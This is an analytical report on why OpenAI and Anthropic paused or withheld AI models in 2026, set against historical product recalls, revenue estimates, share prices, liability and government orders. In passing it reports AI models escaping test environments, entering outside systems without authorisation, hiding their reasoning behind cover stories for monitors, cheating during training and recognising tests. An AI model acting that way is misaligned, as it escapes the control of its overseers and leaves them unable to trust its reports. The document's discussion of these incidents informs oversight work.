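Press reports add independent sources but lose detail. Headlines from the same two days variously described OpenAI as cancelling, delaying or holding off on GPT-6.1 Astra, which are different decisions. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026), an Associated Press story, places the September pause after OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had gone into government websites. Reuters later gave the research model's escape as the cause. Both stories may be accurate, since the disclosure and the escape came within days of each other, but they suggest different motives. If the public disclosure prompted the pause, OpenAI may have been protecting its reputation, whereas if the escape inside its own network did, OpenAI was more plausibly afraid of another escape.

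### The conditions for restraint in 2026

The attack on Hugging Face, like the Tylenol poisonings, was easy to trace. It had a named victim and a known source, and OpenAI's pause followed quickly. With GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI acted because of its own tests, before any customer was harmed. Few of the recalls in earlier sections began that early. But OpenAI had unusually good reason to trust its tests, because it had just seen what its models could do outside them.

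OpenAI risked little revenue. It stopped training some models and withheld others, but it never stopped selling one that customers already relied on. It could also return to the market quickly, as Johnson & Johnson did with its sealed capsules. Customers could use the older Astra during the seven weeks before a cheaper and more capable one came out.

No agency had ordered OpenAI to do any of this. Alabama had opened an investigation into the Hugging Face breach in late August, and politicians from both major American parties supported limits on AI development, but President Trump had called the warnings a hoax. The threat of a federal law was much weaker than the one DuPont faced in 1988, so it probably doesn't explain much of OpenAI's behaviour. OpenAI's own framework and its reputation with business customers are more likely explanations.

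OpenAI's rivals did not pause with it. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic considered a pause unnecessary as long as it followed its own safeguards, and that both companies were preparing to go public. OpenAI paused anyway, and did so again a month later. Google, by contrast, gave up its caution over LaMDA in 2023 within weeks of a rival's success. But Google had no public chatbot then, while OpenAI already had a leading product and was pausing for days or weeks.

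Altman publicly defended the August slowdown and Jain explained the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, so senior people at least supported the decisions. The longest pause kept an improved Astra off the market for 50 days. OpenAI decided for itself when each pause had achieved enough, and so far it has been able to declare every safety problem it has faced solved within two months.

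## Anthropic's withheld models and delayed training

OpenAI's longest delay of 2026 kept an improved model from customers for 50 days. Anthropic, its closest rival, kept a new class of model from most customers for about four months that year, and in November it postponed training the next one. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, sells a family of models called Claude. Its shares began trading in November 2026, so a share price is available in this case.

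### The first Claude

Anthropic had a working version of Claude in 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Anthropic used the model for safety research and didn't sell it. Claude came out in March 2023, according to Financial Express' *From AI safety startup to Wall Street* (2026). At first only users Anthropic had approved could use it, and the general public didn't get access until Claude 2 came out in July, according to Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity*.

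The wait may have cost Anthropic a great deal of revenue, because ChatGPT's early start made OpenAI a household name. But the likely cost looked small in 2022, when Anthropic had around 40 employees, had just raised $580 million, and had no sales to lose. Nobody knew how popular a chatbot would be, so the decision is little evidence of how much revenue the company would knowingly have given up. Like Google with LaMDA, Anthropic also began selling within months of ChatGPT's success.

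### Mythos, from February to June

Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026, and they were unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In April the company introduced Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, which gave selected organizations access for cybersecurity work. General customers could not buy a Mythos-class model until June, after stronger safeguards against hacking were in place.

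Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in an October post that as a result "we likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" (reported in Constantin, 2026, *I take responsibility*). The claim is plausible. That same month, Anthropic said that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. Anthropic had first had a model with that ability about eight months earlier, but general customers had been able to buy one for only half of that time.

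The lost revenue is harder to estimate. Anthropic took in $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026, so four months of sales came to roughly $11 billion. If an earlier release had raised sales by 5 percent, the same invented figure used for GPT-6.1 Astra, the delay cost about $540 million. Mythos was a much bigger advance than GPT-6.1 was meant to be, so the increase might have been larger. At 20 percent, the delay would have cost $2.2 billion. Timing matters a lot because new models can bring in most of a developer's revenue. More than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in one recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*.

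Two things made the sacrifice smaller. A restricted release uses less computing power, and Anthropic may not have had enough to serve such a large model to everyone in the spring. The company could also use the model itself. By August its staff were using Mythos 5 "heavily" for coding and for generating data, so a company can still use a model it keeps off the market to help build the next one.

An unauthorized group also got around the restriction and gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it, according to the blog Tech Trenches. Still, the organizations in Project Glasswing had about two months to look for flaws in their software before the general release. This is the clearest case of restraint by an AI developer so far, because Anthropic held back a finished product with a known market for months without a legal order to do so.

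### Who took Fable 5 offline

Fable 5, the Mythos-class model for general customers, went offline for about 18 days shortly after its launch because the American government had flagged Anthropic's models as dangerous. Fortune (2026) reported in mid-June that the dispute concerned a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Anthropic called the vulnerabilities minor and said that rival models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could produce the same results without a jailbreak. Dozens of security executives signed a letter of support organized by Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook. The letter described the disputed capability as normal for any model built to write secure code.

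The suspension doesn't count as restraint in any useful sense, because Anthropic was publicly arguing that the danger was small while its models were offline, even if the government never issued a binding order. At most, it resembles a recall that the FDA requests and then records as voluntary.

Anthropic's defence is also in slight tension with Amodei's later claim of a several-month lead. If GPT-5.5 could do the same things in June, the lead was smaller than his claim suggests. Both statements can still be true, because the June dispute was over particular flaws, and a model can be well ahead overall even if other models can find those flaws too.

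### Model 2 and the August reassignments

In August Anthropic disclosed that it had a model stronger than Mythos and no plans to release it. The company told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it never means to sell, and that this model, "Model 2", was one of them (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). It therefore gave up nothing by keeping the model in-house, where staff were already using it at work.

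A less noticed decision that month did delay Anthropic's own work. Claude models had broken out of their test environments and into real computer systems after an error left the environments connected to the internet. Anthropic suspended some of its cybersecurity tests and paused the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, gave pretraining researchers security tasks, and stopped developing new product features, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before returning to its usual work. The 150 engineers were nearly 3 percent of a workforce of about 5,300.

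On 12 September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for the whole industry to slow down. He defined "pacing" as taking enough time to make models safe, and said it didn't mean halting training. Anthropic committed to only one step on its own, giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. A week later, three sources told Reuters that the company was considering releasing a new model to counter the momentum of GPT-6 Astra (*Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September.

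### Amodei's answer to Nathan Calvin

Amodei made his claim about Mythos in response to a dispute over lobbying. In mid-October Politico reported that Anthropic had been promoting a draft bill in Congress. The draft would have let only the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. It would also have overridden some state rules. Critics said these included parts of SB 53, a California AI safety law that Anthropic had endorsed the year before.

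Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI, wrote on 19 October that Anthropic's response to the backlash was "still not really engaging with the heart" of the issue. Amodei replied two days later that the company could have handled some of Calvin's points better, and he listed nine decisions that he said had cost it commercially and made AI safer.

The Mythos delay cost Anthropic the most among the examples whose cost can be roughly estimated. Amodei also pointed to Anthropic's safeguards against biological weapons, which he said are strict enough that biologists joke about them and rivals use them to promote their own products. The safeguards cost Anthropic revenue each time they frustrate a customer, and anyone can check them by asking Claude a biology question and seeing whether it refuses.

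Anthropic also lost sales by turning away companies under Chinese control. But Amodei supports export controls on China, so the decision served his politics as well as safety.

The remaining items are weaker evidence of restraint. Anthropic's support for SB 53 may have hurt the company, but the law also binds its rivals, and DuPont showed that a firm can want such a law for its own reasons. The list also included a June essay in which Amodei argued that Mythos had proved that AI models were "tools of global and national strategic consequence", and that governments had to start acting. Publishing the essay may have annoyed officials or investors, but it didn't keep any Anthropic product off the market.

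The list addresses a different complaint from Calvin's. A company can withhold a dangerous model and still lobby for a weak law, and it has a motive to do both if it sees regulation as the bigger threat to its business. Calvin's criticism had some effect. Within days an Anthropic policy lead said the company would change the language on state laws, and in November Amodei wrote that a federal law should mostly be a minimum standard that states could build on.

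Anthropic had also faced consequences for a refusal unrelated to a dangerous model. According to its share prospectus, it opposed the use of its technology for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the administration then moved to restrict its government business. A court ruled largely for Anthropic in August, but in September an appeals court upheld a separate decision to label the company a supply-chain risk. The firms that stopped selling facial recognition to the police did not face a customer as powerful or as hostile.

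The blogger thezvi considers the record mixed. In this view, Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't, and at other times circumstances force its decision in ways outsiders can't easily see. The Fable 5 suspension is a good example of a forced decision.

### Three steps announced on 30 November

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, proposed a law to regulate frontier AI and described the steps Anthropic was already taking on its own. Three of Anthropic's steps involve delays, and press coverage tended to treat them as one.

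| Step | What has to wait | For how long | What carries on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later pretraining | Training of the next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Sales and work on existing models |
| Hold on general release | Some new frontier models | Until safeguards against misuse are good enough | Sales of models already released |
| Research wait | Use of each new frontier model to make later ones more capable | 14 days | Safety, alignment and security work |

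The headline of Nolan's (2026) Fortune story, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, combines the first two steps. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* (2026) went further, reporting that the new Claude's release had moved to January, which is actually when training is due to start. Pretraining alone can take weeks or months, and the model then needs more training and testing, so customers would not have had it by January under either the original or the delayed schedule.

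Amodei said that no incident had prompted the training delay, which was meant to make the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) harder to steal and to improve its alignment. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to this work and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company had also built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The amount of work suggests that the delay was more than a gesture, though a company with $2 trillion ambitions would want to protect its main asset from theft anyway.

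The hold on general release most resembles the Mythos delay because it withholds models that could be earning money. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* attributes the hold to safeguards that weren't yet strong enough to prevent misuse. Its cost depends on which models are held back and for how long. Scripps News, which carried CNN's report, quotes Amodei describing "costly delays" to both internal and external launches.

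The 14-day wait is the smallest step but the only one aimed at recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. Amodei wants a law that would impose a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, and he called the company's version an experiment. Anthropic's researchers can presumably keep using the previous model, so they lose only the advantage of the newer one for two weeks.

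### The same delay in the prospectus

Anthropic had disclosed a training delay to investors five weeks earlier, in the prospectus it filed on 26 October. In the risk factors, it wrote that it had "recently" chosen to delay pretraining a new frontier model "for more than a month" to protect the weights from theft. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that the company warned investors that pauses could delay revenue and leave it trailing competitors.

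This is very probably the delay that Amodei described in November. A company can choose in October to postpone a run due in November, and Tech Trenches treats the two delays as the same. The wording could also fit an earlier pause that was already over, which is how some newspapers read it.

The documents differ in tone because they have different purposes. A company that fails to mention a risk in a prospectus can face lawsuits from its shareholders, so its lawyers list everything that could go wrong. Amodei wrote his essay for a political purpose, and he called six weeks "very substantial" for an industry in which the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both documents describe the delay as costly, but the prospectus is better evidence that it was real, because a false statement there could have legal consequences.

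In the prospectus, Anthropic also seemed less willing to act alone. After a close reading, thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* concluded that, apart from the embedded evaluators, the company would slow down only if the whole industry did, and that it was playing down its willingness to pay for safety. The November steps went further than that reading would predict. They came after the company had raised its money, so Anthropic may have been reassuring investors in the prospectus, or it may have had more freedom once it no longer needed to reassure them.

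### The share price on 30 November

The shares closed at $106.45 that day, up $14.57 or 15.9 percent, according to an Associated Press story carried by WPXI. The offering had valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, or $83 a share, so the rise added roughly $260 billion to its value, more than seven times its revenue over the 12 months to September. It is hard to imagine how starting a training run six weeks late could be worth that much.

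Anthropic's shares had traded on only six days before the announcement. They opened at $111.50 on 19 November and fell as low as $73.85 on 25 November, according to *Anthropic-Aktie vor dem Sprung in den NASDAQ 100* (2026). They rose about 11 percent on Friday 27 November, before the essay came out. This trading history is too short to calculate an abnormal return. If the shares often move 10 percent in a day, a rise of 15.9 percent isn't very unusual.

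The announcement was also only partly a surprise, since the prospectus had already disclosed a delay, and other news came around the same time. MSCI, which compiles widely followed share indexes, was adding Anthropic to some of them at the close of trading on 30 November. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic To Join MSCI Large Cap And FTSE Global Indexes* explains that funds that copy an index must then buy the shares. Few were available, because the company had sold only about 980 million shares to the public, or some 5 percent of the total. Over the same weekend, insiders had shared rumours that Anthropic had used AI to find ways of defeating encryption. The company hadn't confirmed the rumours, and some experts thought they were overblown, but they could still make investors think the technology was more powerful.

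The timing within the day helps a little. At 8:53 a.m. in New York, EconoTimes' *ANT Climbs as MSCI’s Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches* (2026) reported the shares up more than 3 percent and linked the rise to the index change. The essay was public by 9:07, when Axios created its story, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). The shares were up about 7 percent when the market opened at 9:30 and later traded at $99, a gain of 8 percent, with the other half of the day's rise still to come. Investors usually react to a chief executive's essay within minutes, while index funds try to buy close to the end of the day, so the second half looks more like index buying. But MSCI had announced its decision more than a week before, so traders who expected the funds to buy could have bought earlier.

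If index funds had pushed the price up for only a day, it should have dropped back afterwards. Instead, the shares reached $121.04 by 3 December. Nasdaq announced the same day that Anthropic would join another big index, which makes it harder to tell whether the index funds' effect was temporary.

The price makes it unlikely that investors saw the delay as a disaster. In the study by Hendricks and Singhal, firms that announced late products lost 5.25 percent on average. For Anthropic to have lost that much from the delay, everything else that day would have had to lift the shares by about 22 percent. A loss of 1 or 2 percent, or a gain, could easily be hidden in these numbers. The rise therefore can't show that investors reward safety or that they thought the delay would cost Anthropic nothing.

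### Objections to the delay

Tech Trenches objects that no outsider can check the dates. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November schedule or will see when training begins, and the company alone decides when its security is good enough. The blog accepts that the prospectus makes an outright invention unlikely. Embedded evaluators could in principle confirm the rest, although thezvi reports that AI companies haven't given them the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Even with perfect access, an evaluator could record when training started but couldn't know when it would have started without the safety delay. Big technical projects often run late, and a company whose training run was going to slip to December anyway could call the whole delay a safety measure.

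Anthropic also kept releasing products, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. A delay in pretraining costs nothing in the quarter when it happens. The loss comes when the new model reaches customers six weeks late, probably when Fable 5.2 is no longer new and sells less well. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter, or about $7.8 billion every six weeks. If the new model would raise sales by the same invented 5 percent, the delay would cost around $390 million. Anthropic therefore did give something up, but it postponed the loss until well after the share sale.

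A more serious objection is that Anthropic's models appear to be improving faster than before. METR, which worked inside the company from 12 August to 29 October, estimated that they were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed around 80 percent of the speed-up to Anthropic's own use of AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the estimate.

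If the doubling is right, then even if the delay stopped all progress for six weeks, which it doesn't, the other 46 weeks of the year would produce as much progress as 92 weeks at the old pace. At the bottom of METR's range, they would still produce about 60 weeks' worth. Amodei's reply, that six weeks is a lot when rivals are only months apart, is also correct. The delay can be a real sacrifice for Anthropic and still do little to slow AI down, given how much faster the whole field is moving.

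The last objection is that Anthropic has a history of loosening its promises. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, it promised to define the safeguards for each level of risk before its models reached the level below. By May 2025 it had released Claude Opus 4 without doing all it had promised, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. The company called the 2023 policy outdated and pointed to a 2024 revision.

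Anthropic made a bigger change in February 2026, when it completely rewrote its safety policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy took effect in the same month that Anthropic first had Mythos-class models.

Defenders of the rewrite argue that nobody can write good rules years ahead for a technology that changes this fast, and that rigid promises can force a company to spend effort on the wrong risks. They have a point. Anthropic held back Mythos, reassigned its engineers and postponed a training run after it had dropped the pledge, so it evidently didn't need the pledge to act. But a promise matters most when it is hard to keep. Amodei wrote in November that if the company came to believe AI couldn't be built safely, "we would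 stop". That leaves the decision to people whose business depends on believing AI can be built safely.

Anthropic's behaviour so far fits the new policy fairly well. It held Mythos back when it believed it had a lead of several months. In September, when GPT-6 Astra was winning customers, Anthropic was reportedly planning a release. By late October, when thezvi thought Opus 5.5 had made Anthropic the clear leader again, the company had chosen to delay training. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model predicts this pattern, which suggests that Anthropic would become less cautious if it lost its lead.

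### How the six questions come out

Neither Mythos nor the delayed training run had visibly hurt anyone, so Anthropic was acting on predicted harm in both cases. The August measures, by contrast, followed break-ins that investigators could trace to Claude. If a Mythos-class model had helped with a major cyberattack, the victims would mostly not have been Anthropic's customers, so fear of lawsuits or a government ban would explain the company's caution better than customer loyalty alone.

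Anthropic had more at stake than most of the firms in earlier sections. It gets virtually all of its revenue from AI, whereas Johnson & Johnson could still rely on sales of baby powder and bandages. But if the guesses above are right, each delay risked at most a few percent of a year's revenue, and Anthropic had more than $130 billion in cash and short-term investments in mid-2026.

No agency ordered the Mythos delay or the later training date. Politics may have mattered more in November than in spring, because the balance of power in Washington was about to shift and calls for restrictions on AI were growing. By then Anthropic had also learned from the Fable 5 suspension that the government could disrupt a launch it disliked.

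Anthropic could still sell the models later. Mythos needed better safeguards first, and the next model needs to be trained somewhere more secure. Rivals kept selling throughout, and cheaper models were catching up. But OpenAI had made its own pauses in August and September, so a delay was less dangerous for Anthropic than it would have been a year earlier.

Amodei announced and defended these decisions himself. The Mythos delay lasted about four months, the longest so far for a model with obvious buyers. The training delay is due to end in January 2027, and Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend it if the safety work isn't finished.

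## Whether the conditions for restraint hold at frontier AI developers

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic held models back for weeks or months. Whether they would wait longer, or lose more revenue by waiting, depends on how closely their situation resembles that of the firms that gave up revenue before them. AI Impacts has made a similar comparison, but of whole technologies instead of single products.

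### What AI Impacts found

Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, argued that people will not inevitably build every valuable technology. Grace, who works at AI Impacts, listed technologies that concerns about safety or ethics seem to have slowed drastically, such as nuclear energy, genetically modified food and human cloning. Small obstacles can also delay a technology that nobody opposes. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to make a drug from it until 1939. Grace guesses that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people think.

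One objection Grace lists is that a slowdown would mostly restrain careful developers and leave the field to reckless ones. Another is that the whole world could never coordinate. Grace replies to the second that coordination doesn't require a world government. Early genetic engineers organized their own moratorium on certain experiments, and many customs survive simply because anyone who broke them would look strange.

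Jeffrey Heninger then studied three cases in detail for AI Impacts. The first was geoengineering, or deliberately cooling the planet, for example by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* values it at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. The second was nuclear power, where countries that held back lost $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year. The third was deliberately infecting volunteers to test covid vaccines sooner, which might have been worth trillions of dollars in total.

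In AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, Rick Korzekwa concluded that social norms can hold back even very valuable technologies, especially when enforceable rules support them. For example, a drug company that had infected volunteers in defiance of medical ethics might not have survived. Scientists have a lot of influence early in a technology's development. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering research, the number of papers on it rose more than twentyfold in two years. Regulators tend to refuse approval because they are blamed for bad approvals and get little credit for good ones.

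Korzekwa's biggest doubt about these cases is whether anyone was really tempted. Pfizer might have earned little extra by selling its covid vaccine two months earlier, because most of the trillions in value would have gone to other people. AI developers can charge for much more of the value they create. Governments, ethics boards and scientists also made most of the decisions. The cases therefore show that a society can hold a technology back, but they are weak evidence of whether a company will hold back its own product.

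Korzekwa adds that risks from earlier technologies usually grew with the amount people built, so two nuclear plants were about twice as dangerous as one. If a single AI system could endanger the whole world, norms as strong as those around nuclear power wouldn't be enough.

The collection is also hard to use for estimating how often restraint happens. Matthijs Maas's larger survey, introduced in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), covers technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built. Maas counts about 160 candidates but says many need much more study. Some may have stalled because they worked badly or cost too much.

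### Which AI harms people can see

In the historical cases, firms generally acted sooner when outsiders could easily tie an injury to the product. Some AI harms are easy to trace in this way. After the attack on Hugging Face, investigators could name both the victim and the developer. Chatbots also leave transcripts, and in 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself, quoted his conversations with ChatGPT in their lawsuit against OpenAI.

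Misuse by customers is harder to trace. A company that suffers a break-in may learn which flaw the intruder used, but usually not which model found it. If several models could have found the flaw, the company can't easily blame one developer.

The developer can keep records of what customers ask its models to do. Like the manufacturer in Ben-Shahar's model, it may know about a harm before anyone else does and have reasons to keep quiet or not to look. Nobody has such central records for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers.

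Tracing harm could become harder as models improve. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported claims that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a "cover story" for the people monitoring them. An investigator who relied on that story could miss the harm or misunderstand its cause.

The worst harms that developers fear, such as an engineered pandemic, have not happened. Korzekwa notes that opponents of nuclear power still cite Fukushima, and suspects that such "warning shots" shape opinion for decades. The hacking incidents of 2026 were milder warning shots, and they led to pauses that lasted weeks.

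### Revenue in the months after release

None of the firms in the historical cases gave up more than about a ninth of its revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic sell little besides access to their models, so permanently withdrawing the best ones would threaten their whole businesses. Delaying a new model would put much less at risk because older models would stay on sale.

Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, argues that even short delays are expensive. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), he writes that developers recover a significant part of a model's training cost in the few months after release. Competitors then catch up and profit margins shrink, so every week of delay uses up part of a "narrow window".

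Suppose, for example, that a model costs $4 billion to train and would earn $8 billion before training costs, spread evenly over 26 weeks. Rivals then match it and the profits disappear. If delaying the release doesn't change when rivals catch up, each week of delay costs the developer about $310 million. A six-week delay costs $1.8 billion. A 13-week delay leaves just enough to pay for the training, and a 17-week delay, about as long as the Mythos delay, results in a loss of $1.2 billion.

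The result assumes that the rivals arrive on a fixed date. If they pause too, the window moves later without getting much shorter. The example also ignores sales of the developer's older models, which would be higher during the delay. A delay before training, like Anthropic's in November, postpones much of the cost as well as the revenue, though the company probably still has to pay for reserved computing power.

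Ball was arguing against government limits on access. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, he announced that he was joining OpenAI, which such limits would hurt. But his argument is consistent with how much of Anthropic's revenue comes from recent models, according to its accounts. Ball also observes that nobody builds a $100 billion data centre to serve a hundred approved companies. A restricted release that lasted for years would therefore undermine the whole industry's plans.

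Anthropic can afford a short delay. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company expected to keep about $117 billion from its share sale. But a headline in NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* puts its cloud liabilities at $750 billion, about eleven years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Those payments are presumably spread over many years, but Anthropic can make them only if it keeps growing quickly, so two years without a new model would be much harder to survive than one bad quarter.

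Google earns most of its money from advertising, so it has a smaller share of its revenue at stake than OpenAI or Anthropic and should, by that measure, find restraint easiest. But it released its recent models faster than those two companies released the ones they held back. Google's models may have been less dangerous, or the incidents at the other two companies may have mattered more than the share of revenue at stake.

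### Liability for harm

The threat of legal action clearly moved Procter & Gamble and DuPont but had little to do with the decisions at Intel and CVS. One new source of legal pressure on AI developers is the European Union's revised product liability directive, which explicitly covers software, including AI, and is due to apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. Courts can order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if technical complexity makes one too hard to prove.

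The directive's main limit is that only individuals can claim compensation, for death, injury, or damage to private property or data. It doesn't cover property used only for business, so a company in Hugging Face's position couldn't claim. It therefore gives developers a stronger reason to hold back a chatbot that might hurt its users than a model that might help someone hack a bank.

In the United States, liability depends mainly on state law, and courts are still deciding whether to treat an AI model as a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother pursue product liability claims against the chatbot company Character Technologies over her son's suicide. People who suffer only a financial loss, as many victims of hacking do, usually find it harder to sue over a defective product.

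Liability could still matter more than it once did, because the developers have become more valuable. At its share price on 3 December, Anthropic was worth about $2.2 trillion. The company in the earlier worked example was worth only $10 billion, so it ignored most of the damage from a $1 trillion catastrophe. A company worth $2.2 trillion could have lost the full $1 trillion, so it would have waited. But this assumes someone could prove the company was responsible and make it pay.

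In a theoretical model, the economist Gans finds that liability after harm occurs usually works better than restrictions in advance, though the best approach depends on how large the possible harm is compared with the benefits. Shavell's model shows that liability deters too little when the harm is more than any company could pay for.

### The government's power to block a model

The American government can also act before anyone has proved harm. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that on 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a formal order, in a private letter, requiring permission before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both models off for all customers to be sure of complying. The department lifted the order on 30 June, after the company promised to address the security risks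 and to work with the government on standards for future models.

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports an official's claim that the administration first tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. If so, the company refused a government request to hold back a model, although it considered the danger minor. OpenAI was more cooperative when the White House asked it to limit GPT-5.6 to a few approved partners, as Gold (2026) reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*. It complied, but said this shouldn't become the long-term default.

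The White House had also made a request about the deployment of Mythos. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* points out that the White House had no specific legal authority to block a model and no clear thresholds for when to block one. Anthropic could in theory have ignored the request, but that risked making a bad relationship worse. The Mythos delay may therefore have been a little less voluntary than it looked.

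A developer that fears a government order has a reason to hold back before one comes, as Procter & Gamble did with Rely. But without published thresholds, it can't know which safeguards would be enough. Lawyers also questioned whether the government can use export controls this way. And the government can't be relied on to be cautious, because it wants American developers to stay ahead. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the approval of Fable 5 as a way to strengthen "America's leadership in AI".

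### Whether a fix exists

Johnson & Johnson and Intel could sell a repaired product within months, while Merck gave up Vioxx for good. The AI models held back in 2026 mostly resemble the first two cases. Fable 5, the public version of Mythos, doesn't answer certain questions about cybersecurity or biology, and another model, Opus 4.8, answers them instead. This kind of fix controls what customers can get from the model without changing its abilities.

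A filter like this helps little if the model itself is the problem. According to Mills, researchers have not found technical ways to control the most advanced models. Some insiders think they will, but others doubt it and want companies to stop training new ones. One difficulty is that a capable model can learn to cheat for a high score during reinforcement learning. Another is that models can recognize when someone is watching them.

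If the doubters are right, a developer could be in Merck's position with its most important product and might not realize it. A researcher told Mills that if models become smarter than people, "they will in fact be able to trick us successfully". Tests are better evidence that a repaired heater no longer catches fire than that a model no longer misbehaves, because the model may only have learned to recognize the tests. The company could then sincerely but wrongly announce that it had fixed the problem.

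### Google's releases and open-weight models

Rivals in the historical cases usually kept selling, and Google did the same while OpenAI was withholding GPT-6.1 Astra and preparing its replacement. Google released Gemini 4 Argon to paying customers worldwide on 13 October, according to Financial Express' *Google launches Gemini 4 Argon with focus on coding, robotics and enterprise* (2026). It also charged developers half its standard price until the end of November, giving customers another reason to switch.

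A stronger model, Gemini 4 Carbon, followed within a month. Newsbricks' *Google Launches Gemini 4Carbon With Advanced AI Capabilities* (2026) reports that Google gave it to a limited group of cybersecurity specialists on 28 October and released it widely on 10 November, after collecting feedback and strengthening its safety measures. KultureGeek's *Gemini 4 Carbon, l'IA la plus puissante de Google, est disponible* reports, probably using Google's own figures, that Carbon beat GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 on most benchmarks. Google's *The latest AI news we announced in November 2026* (2026) also covers Gemini 4 Neon and Hydrogen, so the company released four models in under seven weeks.

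The restricted phase lasted 13 days for both Argon and Carbon, compared with four months for Mythos. Even so, it suggests that Google also sees some reason to give defenders access first.

These releases made waiting more expensive for OpenAI and Anthropic, but both still waited. OpenAI held back its new Astra for another week after Carbon's general release. Anthropic had already decided to delay training when Carbon went on sale, and it publicly committed to the delay afterwards.

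Google is also an unusual rival because it owns part of Anthropic. Zinner reports that Google bought about $10 billion of new shares during the public offering. In the race model described earlier, a developer that minds losing less can take more safety precautions, and owning part of the winner would make losing less painful. But $10 billion is under 1 percent of Anthropic's value, so this purchase alone can't change Google's incentives much.

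Open-weight models limit how long a company can keep a capability from the public by withholding its own model. Anthropic says the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.3 was about eight months behind Mythos at hacking. That gap is useful if defenders use the time to repair software. It's also roughly the longest that one company can delay public access alone, at least for hacking, because nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. Anthropic supports tighter controls on Chinese AI, so it had some motive to make the gap look small.

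### Boards, trusts and founders

Senior managers made the earlier decisions, usually at companies whose ordinary shareholders could vote out the directors. Anthropic's public shareholders have much less power. If they dislike a safety delay, they can sell their shares, but they can't outvote the people who ordered it. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that an independent Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, and that the seven founders together hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters.

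Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a legal form that requires its directors to weigh the public good against profit. NDTV Profit reports that the company warned investors it might delay or abandon opportunities because of this duty. The warning would make it harder for shareholders to claim that they hadn't expected a costly pause.

These arrangements protect managers who want to hold back, but only the trust could restrain managers who don't. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) reports that the trust can stop company decisions. According to NDTV Profit's account of the prospectus, the trust's power is more indirect, since it can replace most of the directors but can't itself dismiss Amodei. The trust has also been slow to use its powers. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that in early October one of the trust's four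 board seats was vacant and the chief executive could break ties. The same post notes that the agreement governing the trust isn't public, so outsiders don't know who could change or dissolve it.

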